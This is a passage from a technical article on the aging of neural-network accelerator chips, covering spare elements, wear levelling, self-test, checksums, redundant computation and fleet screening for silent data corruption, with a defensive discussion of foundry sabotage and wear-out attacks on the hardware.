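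A dishonest foundry could get the same result by rewiring a replica so that it ages faster than the real paths. The new chip would pass its tests because the replica would start with the right delay. Later, the controller would raise the voltage to compensate for slowing that had happened only in the replica, and the extra voltage would wear the chip.

A cap on the voltage would limit the damage. Once the chip reached the cap, the controller would have to slow the clock or prompt the operator to reduce the network's precision. The controller should also be able to lower the voltage after a temporary disturbance.

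As with recalibration settings, recording every voltage increase would help the owner notice an attack earlier. By the sixth-root law, natural aging would take about four and a half years to add the last 10 millivolts of a 105-millivolt shift. A chip that suddenly needs two increases within a few months, after several years in service, probably has a new source of stress. The source could be a failed fan or a change in workload, so the owner would need the detectors' error records to tell whether the wear was general or limited to a few paths.

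## Spare units, shared wear and fault screening

The elements of a systolic array share a clock and usually a power supply, so one worn element can force the whole array to run more slowly or at a higher voltage. A chip that can work without that element avoids both. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual choices: isolating the faulty element, redoing its work on a spare or, in extreme cases, retiring the whole accelerator.

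### Skipping a worn element

A few faulty multiply-accumulate (MAC) units can sharply reduce a neural network's accuracy. In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) simulated a 256-by-256 array modelled on Google's TPU, with stuck-at faults that held some internal wires permanently at 0 or 1. With four faulty units out of about 65,000, the accuracy of a speech recognition network fell from 74.13% to 39.69%. The faults often affected the leading bits of a unit's output, which made the sums far too large.

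In this array, each weight stays in one element while the activations stream past, and partial sums move down the columns. Zhang and colleagues added a switch to each element that lets the partial sum skip a faulty MAC unit, as if the element's weight were zero. Neural networks can usually tolerate this because they often work well after software has removed, or pruned, many of their weights. The switches add about 9% to the area and don't slow the computation.

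A large weight matrix has to pass through the array in blocks, and each element holds one weight from each block. A dead element therefore removes the weight at the same position in every block. In the image classifier AlexNet, one dead element removed a whole channel of a filter, which is one reason AlexNet lost more accuracy than the two simpler networks in the study.

Those two networks, which recognised speech and handwritten digits, lost almost no accuracy with a quarter of the elements dead. With half dead, the remaining weights needed retraining, after which the accuracy loss was 0.1% for the speech network and 8% for AlexNet. Retraining AlexNet took about an hour per chip, or 12 minutes with fewer passes through the data. Each chip needs its own retrained network because its dead elements are in different places. If aging has disabled only a few elements, retraining is probably unnecessary,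 since four dead elements remove 0.006% of the weights.

Zhang and colleagues warn that loading a zero weight into a faulty element is not the same as bypassing it, because a wire stuck at 1 can still corrupt the partial sum passing through. But a worn element is slow rather than broken. If its weight is zero, its product never changes and adding it causes no carries, so the partial sum should pass through quickly. Setting weights to zero in software might therefore be enough to retire worn elements on existing chips that have no bypass switches. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and left aging to future work.

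### Spare rows, columns and shared spares

Skipping an element changes the network's results, so if the owner needs the original results, other elements must do the missing work. The simplest method is to stop using the whole column that contains the faulty element and treat the array as a narrower one. A layer with 4,096 outputs takes 32 passes on an array with 128 columns and 33 passes, or 3% more, on one with 127. A layer with exactly 128 outputs would take two passes instead of one.

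Designers can avoid this loss by adding a spare column or row. An extra column gives each row one spare element, which can replace any single faulty element in that row. *HyCA* (Liu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) tested such schemes on a simulated 32-by-32 array with 32 spares. The schemes could seldom repair the array when 1% of its elements, or about ten, were faulty. If ten faults are scattered at random, the chance that no two share a row is about 22%. Without repair, the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 mostly fell to zero once more than 1% of the elements were faulty.

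HyCA puts 32 spare multipliers beside the array and lets them take over the work of any element. It works as follows:

1. A small table lists the positions of the faulty elements.
2. As weights and activations enter the array, two small memories keep copies of them.
3. The spare multipliers use the copies to recompute the faulty elements' results, 32 cycles behind the array.
4. The chip writes the correct results over the wrong ones while the array isn't using the output memory.

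Each spare multiplier can do the work of one element at full speed, so HyCA can repair 32 faults, or 3.1% of the array, wherever they are. If there are more faults, it stops using some columns and runs more slowly. With 6% of the elements faulty, it ran neural networks up to nine times as fast as an array with one spare per row. HyCA also has one backup for every four spare multipliers.

In *FSA*, Zhao, Wang and Louri propose a similar shared module for a 256-by-256 array and describe its overheads in more detail. A spare row or column adds only 0.9% to the area, but the links and switches connecting it to the array add another 11.6%. The shared module, with 256 recomputing units, reads its data directly from the input memory and needs few of these connections.

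| Method | Array | Faulty elements it can handle | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping, with retraining (Zhang and colleagues) | 256 × 256 | 50%, with 0.1% to 8% less accuracy | 9% area |
| Spare row or column (Zhao and colleagues) | 256 × 256 | One per column or row | 12.5% area, 12.6% static power |
| Shared module (Zhao and colleagues) | 256 × 256 | About 1.2% without delay | 3.1% area, 1.2% static power |
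| Shared multipliers (Liu and colleagues) | 32 × 32 | 3.1% without delay | Less area than spare rows or columns |

The 1.2% in the table comes from a formula in Zhao and colleagues' paper. For an N-by-N array with K faulty elements and n recomputing units, where n divides K, recomputing takes N × K/n + n cycles and the array needs 4N − 1. With N and n both 256, the two times are almost equal at 768 faulty elements, which is 1.2% of the array. At a fault rate of 5%, the formula gives a running time about 3.5 times that of a healthy array. However, the paper's charts for AlexNet and ResNet-50 show running time increasing to at most 1.6 times, even at fault rates of up to 30%. This may be because these networks leave much of the array unused, so many of the faulty elements had no work to redo.

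The 3.1% area figure may also be incomplete. When weights stay in place, the array has to cancel a faulty element's contribution before it adds the recomputed one. Zhang and colleagues needed 9% more area for that step alone.

Chip makers already use spares to deal with manufacturing defects. The Cerebras patent *Processor element redundancy for accelerated deep learning* (Arekapudi, James and colleagues, 2022) describes a wafer-sized AI chip with extra connections that let spare processor elements replace defective ones. The same connections could in principle let a spare replace an element that wears out later, if the chip can find the worn element and change the routing while in service.

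### Four spares for 16,384 elements

Spares are very effective when elements fail independently. Suppose that each element of a 128-by-128 array has one chance in 10,000 of failing during the chip's planned life. On average, 1.64 of the 16,384 elements will fail, and the chance that none does is 0.9999¹⁶³⁸⁴, or about 19%. The chance of at most four failures is very nearly

e^(−1.64) × (1 + 1.64 + 1.64²/2 + 1.64³/6 + 1.64⁴/24) ≈ 97%

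Four spares, each able to replace any element, raise the chance of a fully working array from 19% to 97% if the spares themselves work. They increase the number of elements by only 0.02%, but also require extra wiring.

Now suppose that the elements are sound, but there is one chance in 10,000 that a foundry has rewired the adders in all of them. Each element still has one chance in 10,000 of failing, and the average number of failures is still 1.64, but either no elements fail or all 16,384 do. Spares don't help in either case, because they are not needed if no elements fail, and they contain the same rewired adders if all of them do.

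Malicious programs can also make elements fail together. Suppose the clock allows 10% of added delay, and the elements' slowdowns follow a bell curve with a mean of 6.3% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. About one element in 10,000 is then too slow. An attack that stressed every element as strongly as the Targeted Wearout Attack stresses its target path would multiply each slowdown by 1.39. This would raise the mean to 8.8% and widen the differences between elements by the same factor, leaving nearly a fifth of the array, or about 3,000 elements, too slow.

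Neither shared-spare design could repair that many without slowing down greatly. Skipping the elements might work for a while, since some networks tolerate losing a quarter of the array. But by the sixth-root law, half the elements would be too slow by the time the chip was 2.2 times as old.

Whether spares can make up for the damage depends on its pattern as well as its amount. Every element in a row receives the same activations, so an attacker could choose inputs that wear out a whole row. Four shared spares could not replace the row's 128 elements, and neither could an extra column. An extra row could, because each column would have lost only one element.

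A spare also has to be less worn than the element it replaces. In the row and column designs that Zhao and colleagues simulated, the spares stay on even when there are no faults, so they age with the rest of the array. The shared module keeps its recomputing units off until it needs them, which lets their transistors rest.

### Rotating the work

Elements in the same array can age by different amounts, so Heidary and Joardar gave each one its own sign selector. Wear levelling reduces the difference by moving work around to give the busiest elements some idle time before they fail.

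*Proactive Aging Mitigation in CGRAs through Utilization-Aware Allocation* (Brandalero, Lignati and colleagues, 2020) simulated this on a coarse-grained reconfigurable array. This is a grid of simple arithmetic units whose connections change for each piece of a program. Software normally fills the grid from the top left corner. In a 4-by-8 grid, every piece of the test programs used the top left unit, but only 1% used the bottom right one.

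Their hardware moves the starting position each time part of a program runs. Work that would extend past one edge wraps around to the opposite edge, so the pattern gradually covers every position. The programs don't change. In a 16-by-2 grid, rotation cut the busiest unit's time in use from 94.5% to 41.2%, close to the average of 39.7%.

Brandalero and colleagues report that lifetime rose 2.2-fold, with less than 10% more area and a negligible loss of speed. They define the end of life by the delay of the busiest unit, and take a 10% slowdown after three years as the worst case. In their aging formula, the threshold shift is proportional to the sixth root of both time and use, so lifetime is inversely proportional to the busiest unit's use. The ratio of 94.5 to 41.2 is 2.3, which agrees with the reported gain.

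By the same formula, rotation can multiply lifetime by at most the busiest unit's use divided by the average use, so a fully occupied array gains nothing. If a neural network always used the same 96 of an array's 128 columns, rotation could extend the array's life by at most a third.

The formula also assumes that idle units recover. But circuits can age faster when idle if their signals stay constant, as in the processor networks and floating-point units described earlier. An accelerator would have to switch off idle units or give them balanced inputs.

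Researchers have also applied wear levelling to neural accelerators. Lim, Kim and colleagues presented RoTA, a "rotational torus accelerator" for levelling the wear of neural processing elements, at the DATE conference in March 2025, according to Yonsei University's *Publications* page. A torus is a grid whose opposite edges are joined, so work can move from the last column back to the first.

Against an attack, rotation has much the same strengths and weaknesses as moving programs between processor cores. If an attacker could stress only one column of a 128-column array, rotation would spread the stress over all 128, so each would receive less than 1% of it. Rotation would do nothing against rewired adders or inputs that stress every element at once.

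Rotation can also make spares less useful. It delays the first failure by making the elements age at similar rates, so more of them are close to failing when the first one fails.

### Self-test and continuous scanning

A chip can skip or replace a bad element only if that element has been identified. Zhang and colleagues rely on factory tests, which can't find wear that develops later. Zhao and colleagues assume a built-in self-test, a circuit on the chip that feeds test patterns to the array and checks the outputs. Liu and colleagues suggest running such a test each time the chip starts.

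Self-tests find stuck wires more easily than slow paths. A wire stuck at 0 gives wrong answers at any clock speed. A worn path fails only at or near full speed, and only when a particular sequence of inputs sends a signal along it. A chip tested at startup may also have been off for hours, which gives its transistors time to recover, so it could pass the test and begin to make errors later that day.

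HyCA can avoid this problem by testing the array while it runs. The chip reserves some spare multipliers to recompute a few products from one element at a time, using the network's own data, and compares the results. Scanning the whole array takes one cycle per element plus one per column, which is 1,056 cycles for a 32-by-32 array and 16,512 for a 128-by-128 array. At one gigahertz, the larger array takes 16.5 microseconds. Liu and colleagues consider the area of the extra scanning circuitry negligible.

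They check only a few products per element because a permanent fault usually spoils most results. A worn element may be wrong only once in a million multiplications, but scanning is so fast that it should still find such elements. If each scan checks eight products per element, it has an eight-in-a-million chance of catching an element with that error rate. The cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 87,000 scans, or 1.4 seconds. For an element that is wrong once in a billion multiplications, reaching 50% would take 24 minutes.

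The comparison works only if the spare multipliers give correct results. Rewired adders could eventually affect the spares too, and multipliers that scan constantly do not get the idle time that unused spares do.

### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum tests all the results of a matrix multiplication with little overhead. Suppose an array multiplies the activations (2, 3) by a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The two outputs are 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14. Before the calculation, software adds up each row of the matrix, which gives 5 and 7, and stores these sums as an extra column. The array multiplies that column by the same activations and gets 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31, which equals 17 + 14. If a timing error turned the 17 into a 1, the outputs would add up to 15 instead of 31, and the check would fail.

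For a 128-by-128 array, the extra column adds 0.8% more elements, and the chip also needs adders to sum the outputs. A row of 128 signed 8-bit weights can add up to a number that needs 15 bits, too many for an ordinary element. The chip could instead store only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Keeping the lowest eight bits is the same as dividing by 256, but the check would then miss an error of 32,768 in the top bit of a product, because 32,768 is a multiple of 256. Dividing by 255 also leaves a remainder that fits in eight bits, and the check would then catch any error that is a power of two.

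Real errors often involve more than one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, a May 2026 study, injected faults into the gates of a production-class GPU over more than three million simulator hours. It found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. A parity check, which records only whether the number of 1s is odd or even, misses every error that flips an even number of bits. A check on the remainder after division by 255 would miss only about 0.4% of errors of random size.

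Floating-point rounding causes small checksum mismatches even on a healthy chip, so the check must allow a tolerance, and it misses errors smaller than that tolerance.

A checksum shows that some output is wrong, but not which one. A second extra column can locate a single error. Each of its entries is the sum of a row's weights after each weight is multiplied by its column number. If the output of column 9 is too high by 100, the first check is off by 100 and the second by 900, and dividing the second by the first gives 9. The chip can then run a self-test on that column to find the worn element. This method works with full sums, not with remainders.

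Checksums should still detect errors when every element carries the same altered circuit. The extra column processes different numbers from the other columns, so its errors would rarely cancel theirs. The owner would see failed checks across the array, which is a useful warning even though spares could not repair the array.

### Repeating a calculation elsewhere

Repeating a calculation takes more computation than a checksum but works for any operation. The repeat has to use different hardware, because a worn element is likely to make the same error again on the same data. Shifting the work by one column would be enough if wear differs between columns. If all the elements are worn in the same way, the neighbouring element could give the same wrong answer, and the error would go undetected. Changing the signs of both operands for the repeat would send different bits through the multiplier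 and might expose the error.

Repeating every calculation halves the speed, so recent methods for training language models repeat only selected ones. *TrainSDC* (2026) recomputes part of the attention calculation and adds a second, broader check. If either check finds a problem, the system repeats the training step before updating the weights. In tests, the method caught 71% of injected errors in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 63% in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

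The method was much worse at catching small errors. When an injected fault changed 100,000 values, it caught 86% of cases in Llama and 78% in Qwen, but when the fault changed only ten, it caught 43% and 41%. Early wear would probably resemble the smaller faults. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs that processes 2,048 tokens on a 128-by-128 array, each MAC unit does about 2.1 million multiplications, so a unit that fails once in a million would spoil about two values.

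*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also recommends repeating the latest training step when a weight update looks harmful. A worn chip could make the same error again, so the repeat may need to run on a different chip. Lockwood, in *silent data corruption*, suggests rerunning the same steps from a saved copy of the model to test whether the error returns. An error that returns on one chip but not on another points to faulty hardware.

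### Screening a fleet

Companies that run thousands of accelerators continually search for faulty ones. Meta (2025) estimates that silent data corruption now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices. By comparison, random bit flips, such as those caused by cosmic rays, had fallen to about one fault per million devices.

Meta uses three screening tools on its AI hardware and other servers:

- **Fleetscanner** runs tests during maintenance, such as firmware upgrades, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.
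- **Ripple** runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, and covers the fleet within days.
- **Hardware Sentinel** runs no tests. It looks for processor cores on which programs crash or raise other exceptions unusually often. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

Ripple is probably the best of these for finding wear, because it tests chips while they are under load. A chip that is out of service for maintenance may have recovered slightly by the time Fleetscanner tests it. Hardware Sentinel relies on program exceptions, and a slightly wrong multiplication result in a neural network seldom causes one.

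Tests that only check for right answers can't give an early warning. The Targeted Wearout Attack takes a little over eight months to use up a 10% guardband. Fleetscanner would test a chip four or five times in that period, and the chip would pass every time.

Running the same tests with the clock 2% faster than its rated speed would reveal wear earlier. By the sixth-root law, a path under normal use would begin to fail this test after about 14 months, and the attacked path after two months. The operator would then have about six months to find the cause before the chip made errors in service. The test would still have to use the worn path, and Meta says there are too many possible data values to test them all in practice.

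Training needs extra protection because a fault on one accelerator can spread to the whole cluster. Some errors produce invalid numbers, which soon stop the run. Others produce plausible but wrong gradients, and it can take weeks or months to notice that the model isn't improving. Meta's countermeasures include repeating randomly chosen training steps on separate "shadow" machines. If the results differ, training stops, and engineers investigate only the machines involved. To guard against a dishonest foundry, the shadow machines should contain chips from a different batch, since chips with the same rewired adders could make the same mistake.

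The operators' reports don't show how many of these faults come from aging. Meta says silent errors are often due to silicon defects, and gives a chip that fails its checks only after months of use as an example of wear-out. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* names both aging components and manufacturing defects as causes. Meta's rate of one in a thousand covers all silent faults, so it can't be used to estimate wear. Neither source reports a case of deliberate aging.

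An operator could begin to separate the causes by retesting each faulty chip at a lower clock speed. If the errors stop, a signal was arriving late, whereas a stuck wire would give the same wrong answers at any speed. A manufacturing defect can also make a signal late, so the operator would need earlier timing measurements from the same chip to tell whether it had slowed with use.
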